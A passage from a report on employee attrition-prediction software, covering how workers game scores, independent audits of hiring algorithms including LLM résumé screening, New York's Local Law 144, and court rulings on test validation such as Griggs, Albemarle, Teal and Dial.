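Schlund and Zitek's largest experiment is the most relevant to attrition. They asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales, with either an algorithm or a person analysing a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate performance, the average intention to quit, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.20 with the algorithm and 4.92 with the person, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.072). When the purpose was to give helpful feedback, the averages were 4.34 and 4.55, and that difference could also be due to chance. The purpose of the analysis mattered more than whether an algorithm or a person did it. This suggests that employees might accept an attrition score more readily if it leads only to career conversations than if it affects promotion, but the experiment used an imagined job and didn't test attrition scores.

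Even if the gap of 0.28 points were real, it would be small, at about 0.18 standard deviations. Suppose intention to quit has a correlation of 0.4 with leaving within a year, a firm loses 10% of its staff a year, and the link is causal. The resignation rate would then rise by about 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.18, or 2 percentage points, where 0.3 is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a 10% base rate. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in recorded departures would take about 3,800 people in each group, which may be one reason researchers usually measure intentions.

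Recent surveys of workers under algorithmic management have had different results. *The Impact of Perceived Algorithmic Control on Gig Workers’ Turnover Intention* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 190 Chinese food-delivery riders twice, one to two weeks apart. Riders who perceived more algorithmic control were less likely to want to leave (correlation −0.42). *Algorithmic management and employees’ work withdrawal behavior* (Gao and Pan, 2026) surveyed 346 employees of Chinese internet companies once. Those who reported more algorithmic management also reported more withdrawal, such as putting in less effort and avoiding tasks.

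The difference may come partly from the questions. One item on Wu and colleagues' scale is whether the algorithm "intelligently allocates my work tasks", so riders who found the app useful would have scored high on control. KeAi's *Online platform algorithmic control and gig workers’ turnover intention in China* (2026), an academic publisher's summary of another study, reports that tracking and constraints on behaviour raised the intention to quit, while standardised guidance reduced it. Riders who hated the algorithm may also have left before the survey, which would make control look more popular than it is.

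Reactions to algorithms in personnel decisions are more consistently negative. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 73 samples with 24,578 people and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower perceived fairness, less trust and less interest in working for the organisation. The paper also set out to examine turnover intention but does not highlight it among the negative effects, so these reactions may not extend to quitting.

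None of these studies compares recorded departures between employees who had an attrition score and employees who did not. The claim that scoring people makes them leave is therefore an inference from small effects on stress and mixed effects on intentions to leave, and vendors have no better evidence for claiming that it doesn't.

### Gaming the score

Once employees know what a score depends on, some will try to change their score. Computer scientists study this as *strategic classification*, in which people adjust the information a model uses to get a better result. Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. In their credit simulation, applicants alter details such as the number of open credit lines, but their real chance of default stays the same. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that most other approaches start from what each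 person wants, whereas performative prediction assumes that small changes in the model lead to small changes in the data.

Employees might have reasons to raise or lower their own attrition scores. Someone who hopes for promotion will want to look settled and may tell the staff survey that all is well. Someone who hears that flagged people get a bonus will want to look restless. If a firm flags 150 people and 60 of them go on to resign, its precision is 40%. If another 50 contented employees answer the survey gloomily to get onto the list, precision falls to 30%, before counting any effect of the bonus on resignations. At $2,000 per bonus, the firm also spends an extra $100,000 on people who were staying anyway.

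Managers can also manipulate a score. Workday's model uses the survey response rate as an input, so a manager who pressures the team to respond could shift the team's predicted risk without changing anyone's desire to leave.

The evidence that workers game algorithms comes from other kinds of software. Wu and colleagues describe gig workers who change which orders they accept and exploit loopholes in the algorithm. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, three times to study why they comply with algorithmic surveillance, alter it or resist it. In Schlund and Zitek's first study, 107 people recalled being monitored by an algorithm and by a person, and reported more desire to resist the algorithm (3.54 against 2.93 out of 7). "Gaming" the system was one of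 the four forms of resistance on the scale, which measured what people wanted to do, not what they did.

People who change their behaviour in response to a measure may be improving the outcome rather than gaming the measure. Siegel and colleagues cite a study in which monitored airline captains actually used less fuel, especially when they had a target to meet. The test is whether the outcome changes along with the measure. For an attrition model, a firm could compare how well each input predicts resignation before and after staff learn about it, using only people in the randomised holdout so that bonuses don't distort the comparison. If the resignation rate among staff who gave gloomy survey answers fell from 40% before the announcement to 15% afterwards, while the other inputs predicted as well as before, gaming would be a likely explanation.

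## Independent audits of vendors' systems

Most of the evidence a buyer sees about a prediction tool comes from the company selling it. Outsiders can check that evidence by reading what the vendor publishes, by submitting test inputs and comparing the outputs, or by examining the code and data with the vendor's consent. The best-known published audits concern hiring tools, so their results don't show how well attrition products work, but a buyer can use the same methods to audit those products.

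### What vendors publish

In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) narrowed a list of 322 recruitment companies to 18 that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants. In April 2019 they searched each vendor's whole website, including white papers and webinars. They recorded the data behind each tool, the outcome it predicted, and what the vendor disclosed about validation and fairness.

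Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, but only five gave any information about validation, and two of those only claimed to have done it. The most thorough, Good & Co, published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire but nothing similar for the algorithm that recommended candidates for "culture fit". Eight vendors built assessments from data on the client's own employees and generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as sales, performance reviews or time in the job.

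Raghavan and colleagues suggest a legal reason for the imbalance. Some vendors test each model for adverse impact and adjust it until it passes the four-fifths rule, so the customer doesn't need validity evidence under the Uniform Guidelines. Validation then becomes a business decision, and a vendor can have a much stronger incentive to publish fairness figures than to find out whether its product works.

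This kind of audit measures what vendors disclose, not the quality of their systems. Raghavan and colleagues avoided product demonstrations, so a vendor with good private studies would have looked the same as one with none. The method takes few resources, though, and anyone could apply the same questions to attrition vendors' websites.

Since then, several vendors have hired outsiders to examine their products, but there is little agreement on what counts as an audit. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) compares three vendors that all used the term. Pymetrics had computer scientists test its engineering processes, HireVue hired consultancies to assess bias and validity, and Humanly had another company check its chatbot's vocabulary for problematic language.

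One of HireVue's audits caused a public dispute. In January 2021 the company announced that its predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", quoting its auditor, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). According to The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021), ORCAA had looked only at a test for early-career candidates, and critics accused HireVue of using the audit as a publicity stunt. HireVue replied that it had made the report public.

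### Test inputs: the same person, scored twice

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal without working with the vendors. Both products estimate a job applicant's personality from a résumé or social media profile. The researchers collected real applicants' profiles, submitted different versions of each, and compared the scores.

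The auditors based their tests on the vendors' own assumptions. A vendor that accepts either a résumé or a LinkedIn profile assumes that both will produce the same personality scores. For both products, the scores from the two sources differed substantially. Crystal also frequently gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text. A vendor could argue that a LinkedIn profile contains different information from a résumé, but that doesn't explain why the file format changed the scores.

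How much instability matters depends on how people use the score. Rhea and colleagues cite a textbook standard under which a reliability of 0.80 is adequate for comparing groups, while decisions about individuals need at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. For an attrition model, suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the firm flags everyone at 30% or above. The typical error in one person's score, called the standard error of measurement, is 10 × √(1 − reliability). If errors follow a bell curve, this is how often the software would flag an employee whose score would average 27% over many runs:

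| Reliability | Standard error of measurement | Chance of being flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.5 points | 25% |
| 0.90 | 3.2 points | 17% |
| 0.95 | 2.2 points | 9% |

Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither product can count as a valid testing instrument. That conclusion is reasonable for decisions about individuals, but instability alone doesn't prove that a score has no predictive value. A reliability of 0.50 still permits a correlation of up to 0.71 with an outcome, far above what most selection tests achieve. Someone would have to compare these personality scores with performance records to find out whether they predict job performance.

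Later auditors have adopted the stability tests. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, applied them to general-purpose AI models before testing the models for bias.

### Testing competence as well as bias

Webster tested eight AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in the versions available to free users in mid-2025. Webster asked the models to rate three fictitious résumés, for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention, from 1 to 100. Each résumé had 18 versions with names that signalled sex and ethnicity, and one with no name. The direction of bias varied by model, job and group. For example, the fast version of Gemini rated the underqualified candidate for the fraud prevention job lower with any of the names than with none.

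Webster then submitted each résumé for the jobs it did not match. These are two models' ratings for the HR job:

| Model | HR résumé | Fraud résumé | Finance résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, fast version | 83 | 61 | 24 |
| Grok, fast version | 92 | 92 | 89 |

Grok's ratings for the finance and HR candidates showed no difference between demographic groups, which would look excellent in a bias audit, but this was probably because it gave almost everyone the same high score. Across all three jobs, whether the résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings and none of the variation in Grok's.

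Grok's results also show that reliability can be low even when ratings are stable. When Webster resubmitted the résumés with no name, Grok's ratings barely changed, yet their reliability was only 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability compares the differences between people with the differences between repeated scores for the same person. If a model gives everybody about 92, people's scores hardly differ, so a change of a point or two between runs is large by comparison. An auditor should therefore report the spread of scores alongside the reliability.

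Webster also submitted a service worker's résumé filled with nonsensical uses of financial terms, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Some models rated the résumé considerably higher because of these terms. The study covers only three white-collar jobs and consumer chatbots that newer versions have since replaced, so its scores are weak evidence about current products. The design is still useful because it can detect a tool that treats groups equally by failing to assess anyone.

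Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) scaled up this idea in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. Auditors rarely know which of two real applicants would do the job better, so the researchers created résumés for which they knew the answer. For each of 186 job descriptions, they generated a résumé that met exactly the listed requirements, then removed some required qualifications to make a worse candidate or added some preferred ones to make a better candidate. A competent screener should always pick the stronger résumé and should decline to choose between two that differ only in wording and demographic signals.

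Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better résumé in 96% of pairs, but many models did so in 95% or fewer. Larger and newer models did better. Models also often failed to treat equally qualified candidates as equal, and in some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black candidates and women.

Castleman and colleagues call the share of correct choices "criterion validity", but personnel psychologists would not use that term, because the test doesn't include a criterion such as job performance. A model could score 100% by matching résumés to job descriptions, even if the listed qualifications did not predict who does the job well. The researchers describe good results as necessary but not sufficient.

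The method transfers only partly to attrition. An auditor can copy an employee's record, change an irrelevant detail such as the staff number, and check that the score stays the same. It is harder to write two records where one should score higher, because resignation, unlike a job, has no stated requirements. The auditor would have to assume, for example, that a pay cut raises the risk, which could be wrong in some workplaces.

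### Code and data: the pymetrics audit

Pymetrics, the vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games, let outsiders examine its source code. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, call this a cooperative audit. In summer 2020 a team from Northeastern University set out to answer five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule as pymetrics described?
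- Did any model use sex or race as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the checks by supplying skewed data?
- Could a careless or dishonest employee of pymetrics release a biased model?
- Did the way pymetrics prepared its data distort the fairness results?

The team received the code for building models, including seven examples from real client projects, and the full data for one of them. The code calculated the ratios correctly, and no model used demographic inputs. The team tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the data on a client's employees, but the checks caught every attempt. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a colleague's review, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

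The auditors found a possible problem on the fifth question. Some groups of players had more missing data than others, and pymetrics filled each gap with the typical value for all players. The auditors tried more accurate ways of filling the gaps in the test data, and the model still passed the four-fifths rule except at very strict cut-offs. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

The audit did not cover whether the games predict job performance. The auditors, who were computer scientists, said this was beyond their expertise. Pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of its validation results, and they urged the company to publish it. They had also agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule.

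The later study by Bommasani and colleagues, which found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of positions, does not contradict the audit, because the two used data from different people. Wilson and colleagues checked how models were tested before release, on a reference group of past players. They said they could not directly audit whether that group resembled the applicants for a particular job. They were somewhat reassured by the company's policy of retesting models on real applicants and replacing any that failed, but they did not audit that process. A buyer who reads that a vendor "passed an audit" should check whether the auditors used data from real use.

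Harver, another vendor from the 2019 review, bought pymetrics in 2022. In a white paper on Harver's website, pymetrics (2023) compares an AI audit to the safety tests a new car must pass. The comparison fits the 2020 audit fairly well, since neither a crash test nor that audit shows how well the product works.

### Who pays, and who gets access

Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. The Northeastern team tried to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Pymetrics paid the university through a research grant, in full, before the team delivered its findings. The team kept its tests secret from pymetrics and retained the right to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* makes public the contract, the budget, a lightly redacted final report, and an agreement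 in which the lead auditor promised not to work for a competitor of pymetrics.

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), a critique of the conference that published the pymetrics audit, discusses that case and calls for ways to manage conflicts of interest that go beyond disclosing who paid. Payment in advance stops a vendor from withholding the fee after a bad result, but the auditor may still hope for another contract. Bommasani and colleagues later obtained pymetrics data under an agreement that gave the company 30 days to request the removal of confidential information but no veto over the findings. They describe these terms as consistent with Young and colleagues' recommendations.

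Refusing the vendor's money also has drawbacks. Wilson and colleagues argue that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students might end up working for nothing. They mention government and foundation grants as neutral sources of funding. A group of customers could also share the cost of auditing workplace software, since they want to know whether the product works, although an employer may be less willing to pay for findings that could later help someone sue it.

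Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, distinguish three kinds of audit. Broadly, a company's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors it hires carry out second-party audits, and outsiders with no contract carry out third-party audits. They warn that without clear standards, a claim that a product has been audited is hard to verify and may make bias worse. Rhea and colleagues' audit was third-party, ORCAA's was second-party, and the one by Wilson's team fell between the two.

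Auditors also disagree about how much access they need. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe, ORCAA founder Cathy O'Neil argues that auditors should test whether a system causes harm rather than try to understand how it works internally. She also thinks that anyone paid to fix a system should not audit it. Testing outputs is probably enough to find unequal treatment or unstable scores. It is much less useful for finding leakage in an attrition model, because the auditor would need to see the training data and its dates.

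### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires an annual bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law could cover an attrition score if a firm used it to screen employees for promotion.

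Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough to be covered. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to them, so the published ratios are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

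Enforcement has been light. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The required calculation can also hide problems. The city's rules let a vendor supply data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the official worked example appears to merge all the data. They recommend that auditors calculate the ratio separately for each position.

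Even a correctly calculated impact ratio provides no evidence of validity, because it uses only the number of people considered and the number selected. A lottery could pass the audit, because the report does not cover how well the selected people later performed.

### Landers and Behrend's psychological audit

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, observe that audits of hiring tools often compare results across protected groups without examining the assumptions behind the vendor's claims. The psychologists Richard Landers and Tara Behrend (2023) propose a broader approach in *Auditing the AI Auditors*. They note that "fair" and "biased" have at least three senses, based on individuals' attitudes, law and ethics, and technical definitions. A tool can be fair in one sense and unfair in another, so an auditor has to say which sense a result concerns.

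Their framework has 12 components in three groups. Six cover the model's source data, design, development, features, processes and outputs. For an attrition product, an auditor would check how the vendor coded resignations, whether the model used information from after the forecast date, and whether the scores predict who leaves.

Another three concern how the tool's users, the people it affects, and outside observers understand it. An auditor might find that the model is sound but that managers read a "high-risk" label as a sign of disloyalty. The last three apply throughout: cultural context, respect for persons, and the quality of the research behind every claim the developer makes. An audit that examined that research would have covered the validation of pymetrics' games.

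The framework lists what auditors should examine but does not set a pass mark, so two auditors could follow it and reach different conclusions. A full audit would also need expertise in both psychology and software, and far more access than Local Law 144 requires. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that audits won't produce accountability on their own, and proposes specific standards enforced by regulators.

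### Attrition products

None of the audits above covers an attrition product, and it is unclear whether anyone outside a vendor has published an audit of one. A vendor may have commissioned a private audit, so a buyer should ask for the full report, including its scope, who paid for it and which version of the software the auditors examined.

Outsiders would find attrition software harder to test than Crystal or Humantic AI. A researcher can submit a résumé to a personality tool, but an attrition model may need a whole company's personnel records. A customer already has those records. Before signing a long contract, it could ask for a trial system and submit 200 employees' records twice, changing only irrelevant details such as the file format or the order of the rows. The vendor should explain any change in the scores. Even if the scores stay the same, the customer still needs a validation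 study to find out whether they predict resignations.

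## Court rulings on validation evidence

In a lawsuit, the other side's expert can read an employer's validation study, question whoever carried it out and show the judge its weak points, which is more scrutiny than most audits apply. The cases below concern written exams, a lifting test, a drug test and two systems for scoring workers. None concerns an attrition score, and there is no well-known ruling on one, but employers have defended their tests in court with the same kinds of evidence that attrition vendors offer buyers.

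### When courts examine validity

Most of the American cases arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A disparate-impact claim has three steps, which Congress wrote into the statute in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. First, the workers must show that a practice has a significantly worse effect on one group. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the workers can still win by showing that it refused an alternative that would have met its needs equally well with less disparate impact.

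Courts consider validity only after workers have proved a disparity, so their rulings illustrate well how validation studies fail but are little help in estimating how many useless tools employers buy.

### Tests adopted on trust

Case law on validation evidence starts with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power required new employees in every department except labour to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. Employees who wanted to transfer out of the labour department needed either the diploma or passing scores on both tests. Black candidates met these requirements much less often than white candidates.

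The company had no study linking either requirement to performance. A vice president testified that managers thought the requirements would generally improve the workforce. The only evidence about performance showed that employees who had no diploma or had never taken the tests continued to work satisfactorily and advance in the departments concerned. The court ruled unanimously against the company. It held that good intentions were no defence because a test must "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract". An attrition vendor who says that falling email activity obviously signals disengagement is offering the same kind of evidence as the vice president.

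Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which the employer did present a validation study. The employer was a North Carolina paper mill with about 650 workers. Applicants for skilled jobs had to pass the Beta, a nonverbal intelligence test, and the Wonderlic, a test of verbal ability. The mill had simply adopted a national norm as its Wonderlic pass mark. Four months before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a concurrent study. Plant officials ran the study without supervision from the psychologist.

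The officials collected test scores from 105 employees in ten groups of jobs, mostly near the top of the mill's career ladders. Two supervisors ranked the employees in each group without knowing the scores, and the psychologist compared the scores with the average rankings. The Beta had a statistically significant correlation with the rankings in three groups, and at least one form of the Wonderlic did in seven. The trial judge accepted the study as proof, but the Supreme Court found four faults in it.

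One problem was the outcome measure. The supervisors had to say who "did a better job", irrespective of the different jobs that people were doing. Nobody could tell what standard they had in mind, so a correlation between the test scores and their rankings didn't establish that the tests predicted anything the company needed. The supervisors hadn't seen the scores, which prevented criterion contamination, but the question they answered was still too vague.

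The other faults concerned whom the company had studied. The results held for only some jobs, and without a job analysis the company had no basis for claiming that the others were similar. The employees in the study had years of experience and all but four were white, whereas the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. Finally, good scores among people in senior jobs don't show what an entry-level job requires, unless nearly everybody is promoted quickly.

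The court thought the uneven results suggested that the jobs really differed, but small samples could also explain them. By a rough calculation, a correlation in a group of ten people must reach about 0.63 to be significant. Even if the true correlation were 0.50 in every job, only about three groups in ten would show a significant result, which matches the share that did for the Beta. The study was too small to support the tests or to show where they failed. A vendor that splits one customer's staff into a dozen departments and reports only the few with significant results has the same problem.

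The justices also objected that the company's own officials had run the study as the trial approached, and they advised courts to examine such studies "with great care". They gave no weight to an earlier claim of local validation because the company had kept no record of it. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court and said that court could allow provisional use of the tests during a new validation effort.

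### A fair total with an unfair step

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Connecticut's argument that a balanced final result made it unnecessary to question a single test. A state agency had given a written exam to employees seeking permanent posts as supervisors and rejected everyone who failed. The agency set the pass mark at 65, apparently to help Black candidates, whose average score was 6.7 points lower than that of white candidates. Still, 26 of the 48 Black candidates passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%), an impact ratio of 0.68.

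In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), four Black state employees sued after failing a written promotion exam. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%), and it argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that Title VII protects each employee's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black candidates did not remedy the harm to the four who had sued. The state could still try to prove that the exam was job-related.

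Suppose a firm uses an attrition score to remove candidates from the longlist for a leadership programme, then chooses from those remaining so that women and men join at equal rates. The programme's impact ratio is 1.0, but if the score removed many more women than men, the firm would still have to justify using the score. The exam in Connecticut was a pass-or-fail barrier, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a score that managers weigh with other information.

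### A strength test and a fall in injuries

The Eighth Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Dial Corporation* (2006), a federal appeals ruling, is the most useful case for judging claims about results. Workers who packed sausages at Dial's Iowa plant lifted up to 18,000 pounds a day and got hurt more often than their colleagues. In 2000 Dial began asking applicants to carry a 35-pound bar between two frames for seven minutes, at their own pace. Among applicants who took the test, 97% of men and 38% of women passed. Women made up 46% of new hires in the three years before the test and 15% afterwards.

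To show content validity, Dial's physiologist testified that the test closely resembled the work. The EEOC's expert replied that workers averaged 1.25 lifts a minute and rested between lifts, while applicants averaged six lifts a minute, usually without a break. Applicants tend to go as fast as they can, whatever the instructions, so the test was harder than the work.

Dial also claimed criterion-related validity because injuries had fallen after it introduced the test. But injuries had been falling since 1998, and Dial couldn't separate the test's effect from that of other measures it had taken since late 1996, when it began rotating jobs, lowering machines and organising workers into teams. Women had also had a lower injury rate than men in two of the three years before the test, so hiring fewer women is unlikely to have made the plant safer. Dial lost on disparate impact, and a jury separately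 found intentional discrimination from April 2001. Back pay awards to individual women ranged from $920 to $120,236.

The same mistake is easy to make with attrition software. Suppose a firm has 200 resignations one year, then 180, then 162. It buys an attrition model, and the next two years bring 146 and 131. The vendor can truthfully advertise a 19% fall in resignations since the purchase, although they were already falling by about 10% a year and continued at the same rate. Introducing the software at some sites first would have shown whether resignations fell faster there than at the others.

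Even if injuries had begun to fall on the day of the first lifting test, the decline would have been weak evidence of criterion-related validity, because it doesn't compare individuals' scores with their injuries. The test kept low scorers out of the plant, so Dial had little way of learning how often they would have been injured.

### Small differences in large samples

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether an employer has to defend its test when a disparity is small but unlikely to be due to chance. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit considered an annual hair test for drugs that Boston's police department gave its officers and cadets. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black staff were positive for cocaine (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white staff (0.3%).

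The impact ratio for pass rates was 0.99, far above the four-fifths threshold. But the gap was more than seven standard deviations, so chance was not a credible explanation. The trial judge ruled for the city because the disparity was too small to have practical significance. The appeals court reversed this part of the ruling and held that the workers needed to show only statistical significance at the first step.

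The judges conceded that there was merit in requiring a gap to be practically as well as statistically significant. A coin that lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million tosses has a statistically significant bias that hardly matters, and the Uniform Guidelines themselves mention practical significance. But the judges knew of no accepted way to measure it, and the four-fifths rule works badly for dismissals. If the rule compares the shares of officers who keep their jobs, a department could fire 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers and still pass. If it compares firing rates, the department would fail after firing one Black officer and no white officers. The judges also expected other safeguards to stop trivial claims, since proving a small gap takes a lot of data and the employer can still defend its practice as job-related.

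Under this ruling, an employer with 14,000 staff would have to prove that its attrition score is valid if the score had an impact ratio of 0.97 and a *z* of 2.5.

The city also objected that the workers had added up eight years of tests on many of the same people. It developed this argument too late for the judges to consider, but the point is sound, because the usual formula for *z* assumes that every result is independent. Suppose 15 of 30 women and 28 of 40 men qualify for a programme, which gives a *z* of 1.7. If the firm scores the same staff every quarter and nobody's score changes, adding up the four sets of results doubles *z* to 3.4 without providing any new information. The analyst should count each employee once or use a method that allows for repeated scores.

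In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), the First Circuit considered whether a hair drug test was accurate enough. The officers' experts said that cocaine from the surroundings could get into hair, particularly Black people's hair after certain cosmetic treatments. The court accepted that a jury could believe this but still found the test job-related. Nobody had disputed the negative results, which made up more than 98% of the total.

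This reasoning relies heavily on overall accuracy, which can be high even when there are many false alarms. If 40 of the 85 positive results were wrong, the test would still be right 99.7% of the time, but only 53% of its positive results would be correct.

The Massachusetts Civil Service Commission had focused on the positive results and overturned most of the dismissals, because a positive test alone did not make drug use more likely than not. It still accepted the test as a way to narrow down whom to suspect. The federal judges saw no conflict with their own ruling, since they were deciding whether the test served the department's needs, not whether it justified firing a particular officer. They left a jury to decide whether the department should have followed positive hair tests with random urine tests before punishing anyone. An attrition score that flags many people who would have stayed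 could likewise serve an employer's needs without justifying action against a particular employee.

### An exam that was barely valid enough

The First Circuit's decision in *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016) shows how little validation evidence a court may accept. In Boston's exam for promotion to police sergeant, 80 multiple-choice questions counted for 80% of the score and a sheet about education and experience counted for 20%. The city promoted candidates in strict score order. In 2008 it promoted 1 of 213 Black and Hispanic candidates and 25 of the 291 others, so the disparity was not in dispute.

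Boston relied on content evidence and offered no evidence that exam scores correlated with sergeants' later performance. Its expert, the psychologist James Outtz, traced the exam to a 1991 job analysis based on surveys of police officers, which consultants had updated in 2000. Outtz thought the written questions alone were insufficient because they tested knowledge but not enough of the other skills a sergeant needs. He considered the package "minimally valid" once the education and experience sheet was included.

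The judges accepted this by two votes to one. They treated the Uniform Guidelines as persuasive but not binding. In their view, a selection practice is valid if it "materially enhances" the employer's ability to pick people who will perform better than those it rejects. They also accepted the ranking of candidates, partly because serving sergeants had done better than applicants on 53 shared questions. That is weak evidence, since the sergeants may have learned the answers on the job.

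The officers proposed alternatives such as interviews and assessment centres, where assessors watch candidates handle simulated situations. Boston had spent $1.2 million on these methods in 2002, but the disparity hardly changed. Outtz doubted that any method would reduce it much in 2008 because there were only 26 places for 504 candidates, and the officers did not rebut this.

In dissent, Judge Torruella criticized the job analyses. The 1991 analysis was 14 years old by the first disputed exam, and the rule of thumb is that a job analysis stays current for five to eight years. For the 2000 update, eleven experts rated 160 kinds of knowledge, skill and ability, with 72 possible ratings for each, and agreed on every one. Perfect agreement across that many ratings is a warning sign, much as a near-perfect AUC suggests data leakage.

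Judge Young had reached the opposite conclusion about Boston's 2008 exam for lieutenants, ruling in 2015 that it was not sufficiently job-related, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. City of Boston*. The city asked him to reconsider after the sergeants' case, but Maatman and Califano (2017), writing on a law firm's blog, report that he stood by the ruling because the education and experience component "did not rescue an otherwise invalid written exam". Appeals judges overturn a trial judge's finding on validity only if it is clearly wrong, so opposite findings about similar exams can both survive, and an employer with borderline evidence can't predict the outcome.

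### Scores that workers could not check

The best-known American case on algorithmic management centred on due process, not discrimination. From 2011–12 to 2015–16, Houston's school district based a significant part of teachers' evaluations on "value added", an estimate of how much each teacher contributed to pupils' progress on standardised tests. Teachers could lose their jobs because of their evaluation scores, as Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The software company SAS supplied the value-added scores. According to Courthouse News, its proprietary algorithm compared pupils' results with the statewide average for the same grade or course. VAMboozled!'s *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS* lists the teachers' complaints, which included inaccurate scores and tests that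 did not match the curriculum.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let a due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were accurate. The Fourteenth Amendment requires a government employer to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a job that someone has a right to keep. SAS kept its equations and source code secret, and the district would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score because rerunning the analysis would cost money and could change everyone else's. The judge did not decide whether the scores were accurate, and rejected a separate claim that using them at all was irrational, which is a much harder argument to win.

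Earlier federal challenges to value-added scores had failed, as Paige and Amrein-Beardsley (2020) note in *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit*. The Houston case never reached trial. The district settled in October 2017 and, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' union AFT, agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge. The Fourteenth Amendment doesn't cover private employers, so the same argument would not help most workers who are given attrition scores. But a private firm that can't recalculate a vendor's scores will struggle to defend them in a discrimination case, where it has to prove validity.

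In December 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled on software that the food-delivery company Deliveroo had used to decide which riders could book work sessions first. The software ranked riders partly on "reliability", meaning whether they turned up for sessions they had booked. It generally treated absences alike, whether the rider had been ill, on strike or careless. The court found indirect discrimination and ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 to the unions that had sued. Deliveroo had not shown exactly how it calculated the statistics, so the judge could not examine them more closely. The ruling suggests that accurate attendance records would not have been a sufficient defence, because the score counted protected absences as unreliability. An attrition model that uses sick days as a sign of disengagement has a similar weakness.

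### Defects that recur

| Defect | Where it appeared | Evidence it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| No study, only confidence in the test | Griggs | Assurances and testimonials |
| A vague or mislabelled outcome | Albemarle, Deliveroo | Correlations with ratings or records |
| Results from some jobs or people applied to others | Albemarle | Studies from other workplaces; company-wide averages |
| A test unlike the job, or one that omits key skills | Dial, Smith, the Lopez dissent | Content evidence |
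| An improvement that began before the tool | Dial | Before-and-after comparisons |
| A check on final results only | Teal | Impact ratios for a whole process |
| A calculation nobody outside the vendor can repeat | Houston, Deliveroo | Individual scores, and any figure based on them |

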